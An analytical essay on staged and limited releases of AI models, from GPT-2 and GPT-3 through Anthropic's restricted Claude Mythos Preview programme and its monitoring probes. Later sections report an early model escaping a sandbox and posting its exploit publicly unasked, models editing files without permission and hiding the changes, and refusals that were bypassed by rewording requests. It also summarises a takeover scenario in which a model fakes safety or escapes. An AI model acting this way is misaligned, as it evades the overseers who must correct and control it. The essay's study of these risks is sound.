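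| November | 1.5 billion | The final report and a better detector |

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, write that the nine months gave OpenAI time to study the risks of each model size before publishing the next. They also hoped the public would get used to mistrusting what it reads in that time. But each stage released a weaker model to the general public, and the release could not be reversed.

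Four research partners came closest to being a vetted cohort. In May, OpenAI began to share the two larger versions privately. Partners signed a non-commercial agreement, used a secure interface to generate text, or did both. Each agreement took a long time to negotiate, so Solaiman and colleagues suggest vetting a partner once and then giving it access to several models on the same terms. They also warn that more partners mean a higher risk of leaks and hacks. Leaks can happen even when a company shares only access. In 2022, Stability AI at first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

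OpenAI chose its partners itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends that a neutral board decide who gets early access, so that testers cover a wider range of uses and need not fear losing access if they publish unflattering results.

### What the studies measured

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain studied whether readers would believe news stories written by GPT-2. In an early experiment, a person picked the better stories, as a propagandist might. In one group, 72% of readers found these stories credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles.

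A second experiment, in October 2019, removed the human selection. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, all starting from the first sentence of an article about a seized North Korean cargo ship. For each version, 200 people recruited online read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a credibility score from 1 to 10. The averages were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the largest. In written comments, some readers suspected fake news, but none suspected that a machine had written it.

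The difference between the two largest versions was not statistically significant, and OpenAI cited this small difference as a reason to release the largest one. The study supports that argument only weakly. It tested one kind of misuse on one news story, and Kreps and McCain expected the difference to become significant with more readers. The largest version also received top marks on all three questions from 19 of its 200 readers, against 14 for the version below. Because the 774-million-parameter version was already public, the comparison could show only how much danger the final release might add, not whether the August release had been wise.

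The second partner with results in the final report was the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism, which tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2 to their purposes. Its researchers fine-tuned separate copies on right-wing extremist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist writing. They prompted each copy with "The greatest danger facing the world today is", then repeatedly used the last sentence of the output as the next prompt, producing about 50 longer texts per copy. Keyword and topic analysis showed that each copy had quickly picked up the vocabulary of its sources. The texts mostly kept to the intended ideology, with a few slips, such as a passage from the right-wing copy that attacked Christianity.

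This experiment showed that the misuse was technically possible, and a few experts could run it without waiting for a real extremist to misuse the model. It did not test whether the propaganda would persuade anyone.

In May, OpenAI's own staff had a detector for machine-written text that was right 88% of the time for the smallest version of GPT-2 but only 74% for the largest, on a test where guessing would score 50%. In August, OpenAI estimated that a detector in real use would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% or more. By November, a better detector reached about 95% for the largest version, still below that level.

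Because most text online came from people, a detector of machine-written text can be right about most posts and still be wrong about most of the ones it flags. Suppose that 1% of the posts on a website are machine-written and that a detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. Out of 10,000 posts, it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones but also flag 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so more than four out of five flagged posts would be human. With 99.9% accuracy, only about one in eleven would be.

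Fine-tuning made detection even harder. The GROVER detector missed most of the Middlebury researchers' generated extremist texts. However, it almost never flagged human writing, so the researchers argued that even one or two flagged posts in a hundred from the same account or network would justify suspicion.

### Looking for misuse

OpenAI could not see who was running the published versions or for what purpose, so it watched public forums and websites with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns, and consulted security experts and officials. Solaiman and colleagues divide possible attackers into people with little skill, programmers able to build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state hackers.

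OpenAI found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but these people showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by May. Solaiman and colleagues think press coverage in February had prompted the discussion. They report a few explicit plans and some talk of spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had written malicious code. In November, OpenAI concluded it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

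This finding has some value as evidence about the least skilled attackers, who often organise in public, so OpenAI had a fair chance of noticing if they had built something that worked. It has almost no value as evidence about state hackers. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that such groups are hard to observe and that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to countering them. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. OpenAI didn't know how many attacks there had been and would probably have missed most of the skilled ones. The calculations for self-driving cars showed that a clean record barely changes the odds under those conditions.

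Until November, the record also covered only the smaller versions of GPT-2, because the public did not have the largest. The smaller versions' text may have been too poor to be useful to an attacker, and OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as models wrote more reliably and coherently. If so, months without visible misuse of one version are weak evidence that the next larger one would not be misused.

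### Critics and copies

Many academics thought at the time that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). One AI publication wrote an open letter urging OpenAI to release the model. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for AI staged the release of its own language model, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

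Other researchers soon undermined the restriction by building the model themselves, as OpenAI had said from the start that some could. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, intended to publish a copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University published a similar model in August, partly to show that it could be done.

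By November, other organisations had released language models larger than GPT-2, so withholding the last version no longer kept much from a capable attacker. OpenAI acknowledged the larger models but said it had kept to its plan to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. Jack Clark, then its policy director, had similarly told MIT Technology Review that researchers would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes releases, and that OpenAI had to create one because none existed.

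The staged release of GPT-2 had a serious gap as a test case because OpenAI never published an exit criterion. In August, when it released the third version, with 774 million parameters, OpenAI said that a partner's findings or malicious use of that version could change its plans, but it did not specify which findings or how much misuse. It released that version even though it said in the same announcement that research on credibility and propaganda had made it more cautious about releasing language models. In November, it released the fourth version although its detector still fell short of the accuracy it had called for. Both decisions may well have been right, given how limited GPT-2 was, but it is hard to say what result would have stopped either release.

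The public stages taught OpenAI something about benefits, since people used the smaller versions to complete code, correct grammar and write poetry. Most of what it learned about danger came from the partners and its own researchers, who could have done that work without any public release. The stages helped the safety argument mainly by allowing more time for these studies. That has some value, because such research usually takes weeks or months and sometimes years, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* points out.

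### GPT-3: choosing the users

In June 2020, OpenAI began giving developers and researchers access to its next model, GPT-3, through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send text to the model on OpenAI's servers and receive an answer. The API gave OpenAI the control over access that it had lacked with GPT-2.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes how the company restricted access to GPT-3. The model started as a private beta with a small user base and a waiting list. Staff reviewed what customers wanted to use it for. Quotas and rate limits capped how much text a customer could process and how fast. For uses that seemed riskier, OpenAI first ran a pilot with a few customers.

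OpenAI had mainly prepared for influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. Its rules and detection systems targeted dangers such as misleading political content and, for its programming model Codex, malicious software. By March 2022, it had "detected and stopped hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

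Spam and abusive content were already on the list of dangers that OpenAI published for GPT-2 in 2019. The company says it failed to anticipate some of the misuse and underestimated how common the rest would be. At least for spam, real use corrected OpenAI's estimate of how common the misuse would be. Such corrections help a developer decide which dangers its monitors and staff should concentrate on.

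### What OpenAI changed

The clearest example of learning from deployment concerns the length of GPT-3's answers. OpenAI had limited the length of generated text because past influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles by hand. It then ran a pilot study of longer texts and found that the limit had little effect on how often users broke its rules. It came to believe that short posts, which can amplify misleading content or draw more attention to it, might be the greater risk.

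Here OpenAI had a safeguard that rested on an assumption, tested the assumption on a small scale, and changed its mind. This is close to how limited deployment is supposed to work. One weakness is that OpenAI ran such pilots with a small number of customers, and customers with a business to protect have good reasons to follow the rules. Anonymous users might have used longer answers more harmfully.

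OpenAI also changed its tests after finding that the academic benchmarks it had relied on often did not reflect the misuse it saw in practice. Some were too narrow, such as those that measured only gender bias about occupations, while others grouped very different problems together as "toxicity". Many used multiple-choice questions, although the problems arose in open-ended text. OpenAI therefore developed its own measures of toxicity, and classifiers to detect content that broke its rules, including hate speech, harassment and material about self-harm. It also used the classifiers to remove such content from the training data of later models.

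Policy changed more slowly, and OpenAI admits that a lack of clear rules delayed its response to some kinds of misuse. Over time, it adapted its detection and response to the cases it encountered. It ended the waiting list once it was more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse, so experience with restricted access seems to have influenced the decision to widen access.

### How much the GPT-3 record supports

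This is the strongest early evidence that real use can supply what laboratory tests lack. How much it supports *limited* deployment is less clear, because by the time OpenAI published its lessons, anyone in a supported country could sign up and get access quickly. OpenAI did not say how many of the "hundreds of actors" appeared during the private beta and how many appeared after the waiting list ended.

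If most of them came through the private beta, OpenAI's checks admitted many people with bad intentions, so the beta was informative but less safe than it looked. If most came later, OpenAI learned the lesson from open access, and a developer with a small vetted cohort should not expect to learn the same. Customers could also build applications on GPT-3 for other people, so reviewing a customer did not mean reviewing everyone who would use the model.

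Another problem is that OpenAI's "hundreds" counts only the people it caught. Judging how well its monitoring worked would also require knowing how many it missed, which OpenAI itself listed among its open questions. One way to estimate that number is to compare two independent searches. Suppose an automated classifier finds 200 abusive accounts, staff find 100 by checking accounts at random, and 40 accounts appear on both lists. The classifier has then caught 40% of the accounts that staff found. If it catches the same share of all abusive accounts, there are about 500 in total. The two lists together contain 260, so about 240 have escaped both. The true number would probably be higher, because abuse that is hard for the classifier to detect may also be hard for staff to detect. OpenAI published no such estimate and did not report what share of its customers misused the model.

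The misuse reported for GPT-3 was fairly common and mostly of limited severity. The record offers no comparable evidence about rare attempts to cause a catastrophe.

Anyone could run the published versions of GPT-2 and repeat parts of the research, and Kreps and McCain published their survey software. But outsiders could check very little of the evidence from GPT-3, which consisted of customers' activity on OpenAI's servers. The company said in 2022 that it was looking for ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year, but readers of its lessons had to take the findings on trust. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from within the company. A similar arrangement could have answered several of the questions above.

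### How OpenAI now describes iterative deployment

OpenAI has since made iterative deployment central to its approach to safety, but it has changed its account of where the idea came from. In its 2025 statement on safety and alignment, OpenAI attributed its handling of GPT-2 to its older view that AI would advance in a sudden jump, so it made sense to practise by treating weak systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power".

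Miles Brundage objected to the new account. He had helped write both the GPT-2 report and the GPT-3 lessons, and had since left OpenAI. According to Nolan, he argued that the GPT-2 release was already iterative deployment, since OpenAI released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one, and that nobody had based it on an expected jump. He was more worried about later decisions, because the new account seemed to him to require "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before OpenAI would hold anything back. He feared that the company was shifting the burden of proof from the developer to those who raise concerns.

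Nolan also quotes two outside critics. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and change little from one to the next, and doubted that OpenAI's changes would always be that small. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, warned that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful capabilities before the developer has dealt with them. Vetting the first users addresses Chaudhry's objection only for harms that stay within that group.

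A year later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, repeated the verdict on GPT-2. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called the fear of releasing it "a misplaced worry" in retrospect, but credited that fear with leading the company to iterative deployment. The lack of evidence of misuse in 2019 could not have justified that verdict on its own, but years of experience with far more capable models make it much easier to defend. Altman added that iterative deployment was not meant to be the only safety strategy, and that under uncertainty the company would start cautiously and relax its constraints as evidence came in.

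In July 2026, after the trouble with its long-running internal model, OpenAI added conditions, arguing that developers must combine testing before deployment with close monitoring, safeguards that can intervene, and the ability to pause or roll back. The GPT-2 release would not meet these conditions, but GPT-3's private beta comes much closer.

OpenAI applied the same idea to GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) set out a plan to give a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities first, then extend access to more people who defend computer systems. OpenAI expected its safeguards to obstruct more legitimate work at launch than it ultimately wanted, and planned to adjust them. The restricted stage for the model as a whole was much shorter. A limited set of organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT users were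 to follow within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). A few days may be enough to notice common faults, such as safeguards blocking harmless requests, but they leave little time for studies like those on GPT-2.

OpenAI has also become more careful about treating a lack of observed failures as proof of safety. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it expanded the card's alignment section to warn that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a full safety case, but for now OpenAI treats that as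 an "aspirational north star".

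## Claude Mythos Preview: a powerful model for about 200 organisations

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Its Project Glasswing programme gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, and to about 150 more in June. The restricted stage lasted months, whereas OpenAI later planned only a few days for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic, some of its partners and several outsiders published what they learned.

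### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic's main worry was cyberattacks. An attacker needs a vulnerability (a security flaw in software) and an exploit (a working way to take advantage of it). According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the model could find unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers and write exploits for them without human help. In one test, Anthropic gave its models a set of known crashes in an old version of Firefox and asked for an exploit that would let an attacker run their own code. The previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, could do this with only one of the bugs, and not reliably, while Mythos Preview could do it with four. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so success did not amount to a complete attack.

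Outside testers had an early version of the model attack simulated computer networks. One attack, on a company network, would take a human expert more than ten hours. The model was the first to complete it, but failed against a network of industrial equipment. The simulated networks lacked many of the defences that real ones have.

Anthropic could no longer make an inability argument about cyberattacks, and it couldn't yet argue that its safeguards would work. In a May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), it wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model and potentially causing severe harm. Such safeguards are especially hard to build for cybersecurity because a defender checking their own software and an attacker looking for a way in may make identical requests.

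Anthropic withheld the model from general release because of a separate judgement about cyberattacks. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, did not lead to the decision, since Anthropic's assessment under that policy concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. The policy therefore provided no exit criterion either. Anthropic said it would release models of this class once it had developed far stronger safeguards, but it did not say how strong they had to be or how it would measure them. It also planned to develop the safeguards on a less capable public model, so nothing the partners did with Mythos Preview could satisfy this condition.

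### Choosing the partners

*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's April announcement, lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The terms limited use of the model to cybersecurity, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage.

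For the June expansion, Anthropic looked for organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners came from more than 15 countries and had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model. Many of them supply software that other organisations and governments depend on. The first group had included few organisations from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and the second filled some of these gaps. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

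This is a sensible way to decide who most needs to find flaws in their software early, but a poor way to sample the people who would use the model after general release. Adding hospitals and water companies exposed the model to new kinds of software but added no one with a motive to attack. The number of partners is also weak evidence of the number of users, since a company the size of Microsoft could give the model to many staff.

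The US government also influenced when access widened. In April, the White House opposed a plan to add about 70 companies, citing security concerns and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that computing power was "not a constraint" (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). In June, Anthropic added about twice as many organisations as it had proposed in April, after several weeks of what it called close collaboration with its partners, the security industry and the government. Anthropic did not name any result the first group had to achieve before others could join.

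### What the partners found

After about a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they or the model rated high or critical severity, the top two grades. Most partners had found hundreds each. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

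Anthropic did not report how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws had been independently confirmed. It gave much better evidence for its own scans of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anyone can read the code of such projects, and volunteers often maintain them. The model found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in the projects scanned. The next table shows the status of the serious ones as of 22 May.

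| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Flaws from that group that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Checked flaws that were real | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Checked flaws that were real and also high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) |
| High or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 |

Six independent security firms did nearly all the checking. If the unchecked flaws are like the checked ones, the 6,202 include nearly 3,900 real and serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic made this estimate itself and did not explain how it chose which flaws to check first. The 530 reported flaws include some that nobody had checked, because certain maintainers asked to receive everything at once. For those unchecked flaws, Anthropic used the model's own rating.

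Checking, reporting and patching flaws had become slower than finding them. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, look for an existing fix, write a report, and then design, test and distribute a patch. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic said the number of patches was also low because maintainers were still early in the 90 days it normally allows them before it publishes a flaw, and because some projects fix flaws without announcing it.

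### Six months of patching

The problem has persisted. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has been following Anthropic's public ledger of its findings. The September figures below come from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and the November figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

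| Anthropic's findings in open-source software | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Total, at all levels of severity | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |

In eight weeks, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes to its ledger. VulnCheck calls this a failure, but the ledger probably understates the number of fixes. In September, it showed 202 patched flaws while Anthropic's own dashboard showed 421, and VulnCheck itself has traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic. The ledger also leaves out what partners such as Mozilla found and fixed in their own code, and it includes flaws that other Claude models found, so it doesn't measure Mythos Preview's results alone.

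Even with a generous allowance for missing fixes, the backlog is large. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic said it had more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and had manually reviewed about 6,000 of them. That is roughly a thousand reviews a month since the launch. At that rate, reviewing the other 23,000 would take nearly two years, and the model finds new ones faster than Anthropic reviews them.

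The software's maintainers also gave lower severity ratings than the model did. Of the findings that both rated, the model rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. VulnCheck also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real, because so many have been withdrawn or marked as duplicates. The duplicates are a weak objection, since a flaw that someone else has already reported is still real, but they do show that slow reporting wastes work.

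Anthropic responded to the backlog with a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for them. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports and had looked at 34 by early November. He rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity, and had not decided on the rest. Bugs in curl are especially hard to find because experts have audited it more thoroughly than almost any other software, but the results suggest that the 90.6% from May does not apply to unverified reports.

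### How much of this was due to the model

Project Glasswing gave organisations both a new model and a lot of free computing. If they then found more flaws, the model may have been better, or they may have searched more. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by an independent research group, tries to separate these two explanations.

Mythos Preview was clearly ahead of the recent trend in writing exploits. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks and found that it was about seven months ahead, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some sceptics had found GPT-5.5 about equal to an early version of Mythos Preview, but the version that partners received was much stronger. It became the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks, although it finished the harder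 one in only three of ten attempts.

Epoch AI could not tell whether Mythos Preview was much better than older models at finding vulnerabilities. Newly recorded serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but a burst of spending on older models might have produced a similar rise. The security startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Epoch AI thinks the new model's advantage in this area lies mostly in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws matter.

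Cloudflare came closest to running the comparison that would settle this. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes searching more than fifty of the company's code repositories with Mythos Preview and other leading models, using the same supporting software for all of them. The other models found a fair number of the same bugs, but usually stopped before working out whether an attacker could use them. Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs into one serious exploit, then compile and run it to check that it worked. Cloudflare did not publish counts for each model, so readers can't tell how large the difference was.

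Security expert Bruce Schneier is more dismissive. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he denies that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models and objects that Anthropic releases too little detail for anyone to check. The objection is fair, but he would need the same unpublished data to support his denial. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but that reason doesn't apply to a controlled comparison in which two models get the same budget and code and reviewers don't know which model produced which report.

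Confidentiality terms limited what partners could share. Anthropic loosened them in May, after lawmakers and others argued that the terms disadvantaged smaller organisations, according to Quartz (2026). If partners may not share their findings, few people beyond the partners and the developer can learn from a limited deployment.

### Partners used the model without blocking safeguards

Anthropic monitored the partners' use with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They looked for three kinds of request:

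- Prohibited uses that almost never have an innocent purpose, such as writing computer worms.
- High-risk uses that are sometimes legitimate but could do significant harm, such as writing exploits.
- Uses that are often legitimate but have some potential for harm, such as looking for vulnerabilities.

Anthropic did not block exchanges that a probe flagged. According to its system card, the release was so small and targeted that Anthropic wanted to let trusted defenders work freely. In a public model with similar abilities, it planned to block the first kind of request and much of the second. Cloudflare confirms that the model it received lacked the additional safeguards of public models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

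The partners never used the safeguards, so they could not test them. This matters more for the safety case than any of the vulnerability counts. The thousands of real flaws showed that the model was powerful, which made the missing safeguards more important, but they were not evidence of whether those safeguards would work.

The stage's one finding about safeguards was discouraging. Mythos Preview's training sometimes led it to refuse requests even when no external safeguard blocked them, but Cloudflare found these refusals inconsistent. The model once refused to look for vulnerabilities in a project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment, although the code was the same. Another time it confirmed several serious memory bugs but refused to write a demonstration exploit, then answered differently when the request was reworded. Cloudflare's staff came across these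 inconsistencies during legitimate work without looking for them, so a determined attacker would presumably find them too. Cloudflare concluded that any public model with these abilities would need safeguards beyond its own refusals.

Anthropic could also have used the probes to measure how often blocking would interrupt legitimate work, because nearly all partners had good intentions and nearly every alarm about a prohibited use was therefore probably false. If the probes had raised 2,000 such alarms in a million exchanges, for example, blocking would have stopped about one in 500 legitimate exchanges, at least among professional defenders, whose requests look more suspicious than most people's. The same data could not show how many real attacks the probes would miss. Anthropic may have done this analysis internally, but neither its May report nor its June announcement gives any results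 from the probes.

In June, Anthropic gave the partners a successor, Mythos 5, again with the relevant safeguards lifted, and released the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5, with new safeguards (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). In October, it moved the Glasswing partners into one of three access tiers for security professionals, making restricted access a permanent arrangement alongside general release.

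### Unauthorised users and reckless behaviour

A small group of unauthorised users got into Mythos Preview on the day it was announced by guessing its web address, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. The group communicated through a private Discord channel. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member worked for a contractor of Anthropic and that the group guessed the address using information hackers had stolen from another company. The group had used the model continuously since the launch, reportedly not for cyberattacks, and still had access more than two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no sign of any effect on its core systems.

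Limited deployment depends on knowing who the users are and cutting off intruders quickly, and Anthropic did neither here. Better vetting of the partners would not have helped, because the group got in through a vendor. The group's intentions seem to explain the lack of reported harm. A criminal group with the same access would have faced no blocking safeguards.

Anthropic's May and June reports mention no misuse by a partner. This is weak evidence about how other users would behave, because Anthropic had chosen partners who were very unlikely to use the model for attacks.

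There is more evidence of the model itself misbehaving, mostly from before the partner programme. In one test, a researcher asked an early version to try to escape from a sandbox, a sealed-off computer, and send the researcher a message. The model escaped, gained broad access to the internet and sent the message. Without being asked, it then posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites. In a few other cases, early versions broke a rule and tried to hide it. One found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, then kept the changes out of the project's history.

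Anthropic put the rate of such cover-ups below 0.001% of interactions, or one in 100,000. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 300,000 interactions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case at that rate. Few laboratory tests are that large, but ordinary use by a company's staff, or by 200 organisations, quickly reaches that number. Anthropic reported no clear case of a cover-up in the final version, and considered it the best-aligned model it had released. It also thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment risk so far, because people give a more capable model harder tasks and watch it less closely. The partners' work would have provided good further evidence on this, but the May and June reports don't cover it.

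### The case against delaying public release

Some people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI think Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview soon after training it. Their argument, set out in AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, concerns the gap between the models a company uses internally and those everyone else can use. The essay comes from the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI could escape human control.

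The argument begins with a simplified path to an AI takeover. A company's staff use a new AI, before the public can, to automate AI research. That AI helps to build a more capable successor and influences its goals. The company then releases the successor, which takes over if it has both the desire and the ability. A safety check just before the release would come too late to stop the internal AI from settling its successor's goals. The successor might also pass the check by pretending to be safe, outmanoeuvre the people trying to stop its release, or escape. Competition would push the company to release it anyway.

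Delaying public release also has drawbacks. The public and governments fall behind in understanding what AI can do, a few people hold the most powerful systems, and outside researchers can't use the best models to work on safety. The essay therefore recommends against delay unless the developer also slows down development and internal use.

The essay accepts that limited deployment could provide some of these benefits by giving selected researchers, policymakers and businesses access to a model, but guesses that a programme like Project Glasswing misses most of them. It gives little support for this guess, and the record is mixed. Glasswing preserved the benefits of knowing about a model better than the benefits of using it. Anthropic published a long system card on the first day, a government institute tested the model, and partners wrote about their experience. But outsiders spent months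 arguing about whether Mythos Preview was really better at finding vulnerabilities, which anyone with access could have tested directly.

The essay concedes that holding back the first models with a real chance of enabling a catastrophe probably reduces the risk from misuse in the short term. It describes the effect over one to five years as unclear, and says that delay is probably harmful beyond that because society would be less prepared for later, more dangerous models. According to the essay, attackers have a larger advantage over defenders in biology than in cybersecurity, but a model can refuse dangerous biology requests without hindering defenders as much. The essay says the largest drawback of public release may be that competitors could speed up their AI research by using the model in their own work or training on its answers.

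The essay's judgement of Mythos Preview differs less from Anthropic's than it first appears. The essay argues that the model posed no significant risk of a global catastrophe. Anthropic also considered catastrophic risks low under its own policy, but withheld the model because of cyberattacks that could be severe without threatening civilisation. A reader who cares mainly about the worst outcomes can accept both assessments and still want an earlier release.

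#### A head start for defenders

The main reply is that a delay gives defenders time. Zvi Mowshowitz made this case in April, before the essay appeared. He argued in *Claude Mythos* that releasing the model to anyone with a credit card would have given attackers exploits for nearly all the software on Earth, so it was sensible to let security experts patch that software first. The essay considers a more ambitious version, in which developers always hold public models back far enough that defenders keep the largest possible lead. It grants that this might be the best strategy against misuse, but argues that it would take great discipline, cost a lot of money, and leave society exposed if public models ever improved suddenly.

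A developer could use a head start for defenders in a safety case, arguing that general release would do limited harm because defenders have already fixed most of the flaws that the model could find. It would have to show what share of those flaws are gone. In May, open-source software had 75 patches for an estimated 3,900 serious flaws, or about 2%. Large partners that fix their own code did much better. Mozilla, for example, made 271 fixes. Defenders also have limited time. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

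The patching record can be used to argue for or against restricting the model. Slow patching suggests that defenders needed every month they could get. But they were short of people to check and fix flaws, and a longer restriction doesn't provide those people. Anthropic's donations of $4 million to open-source security groups and its later attempts to speed up reporting address the shortage more directly. VulnCheck adds that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 vulnerabilities it traced to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. But the number could also be low because the head start worked.

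#### Delaying internal use as well

One reader of the essay concluded that developers should delay development and internal use too, as its subtitle already suggests. Another thought that a model in internal use was much more likely to attempt a takeover than one in public use. Both comments apply to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff began to use an early version widely on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. For the first time, the company had reviewed a model's alignment before allowing such use, but the review lasted only 24 hours. The version that later posted its exploit on public websites was already in internal use.

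The essay proposes reversing the usual order for models that can nearly automate AI research, so that companies release them publicly before using them for that research. This would close the gap, but companies would lose some of the warning they get from internal use. Anthropic and OpenAI both discovered some of their models' worst behaviour that way, and could respond before many outsiders had access. The essay acknowledges that internal use helps a company judge a model's alignment, and says companies should preferably begin in lower-stakes settings than AI research. A limited deployment could be one of those settings, if outside partners used a new model for narrow, closely monitored work before the developer's staff used it to build the next one.

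## Claude Opus 4.7 and Fable 5: testing safeguards on the public

Project Glasswing gave a small number of trusted users a powerful model without blocking safeguards. During the same months, Anthropic released a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, to the public with new safeguards, so that it could learn from real attempts at misuse while limiting the harm if one succeeded. It planned to put improved safeguards on a stronger model later, and released that model as Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Three days later, Anthropic took Fable 5 offline because of a US government order.

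### A weaker model as the test bed

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public on 16 April 2026, nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 was less capable at cyberattacks than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had experimented with reducing those abilities during training. Anthropic also added safeguards that detect and block requests for prohibited or high-risk cybersecurity work. It said it would use what it learned from deploying these safeguards to work towards a broad release of models like Mythos. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (Axios, 2026) also reported this plan. Security professionals who needed the blocked abilities for legitimate work could apply to a verification programme.

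This design can produce the kinds of evidence that Glasswing could not, because anyone can sign up for a public model, including people with bad intentions, and every user encounters the safeguards. Someone who bypasses them gets help only from the weaker model.

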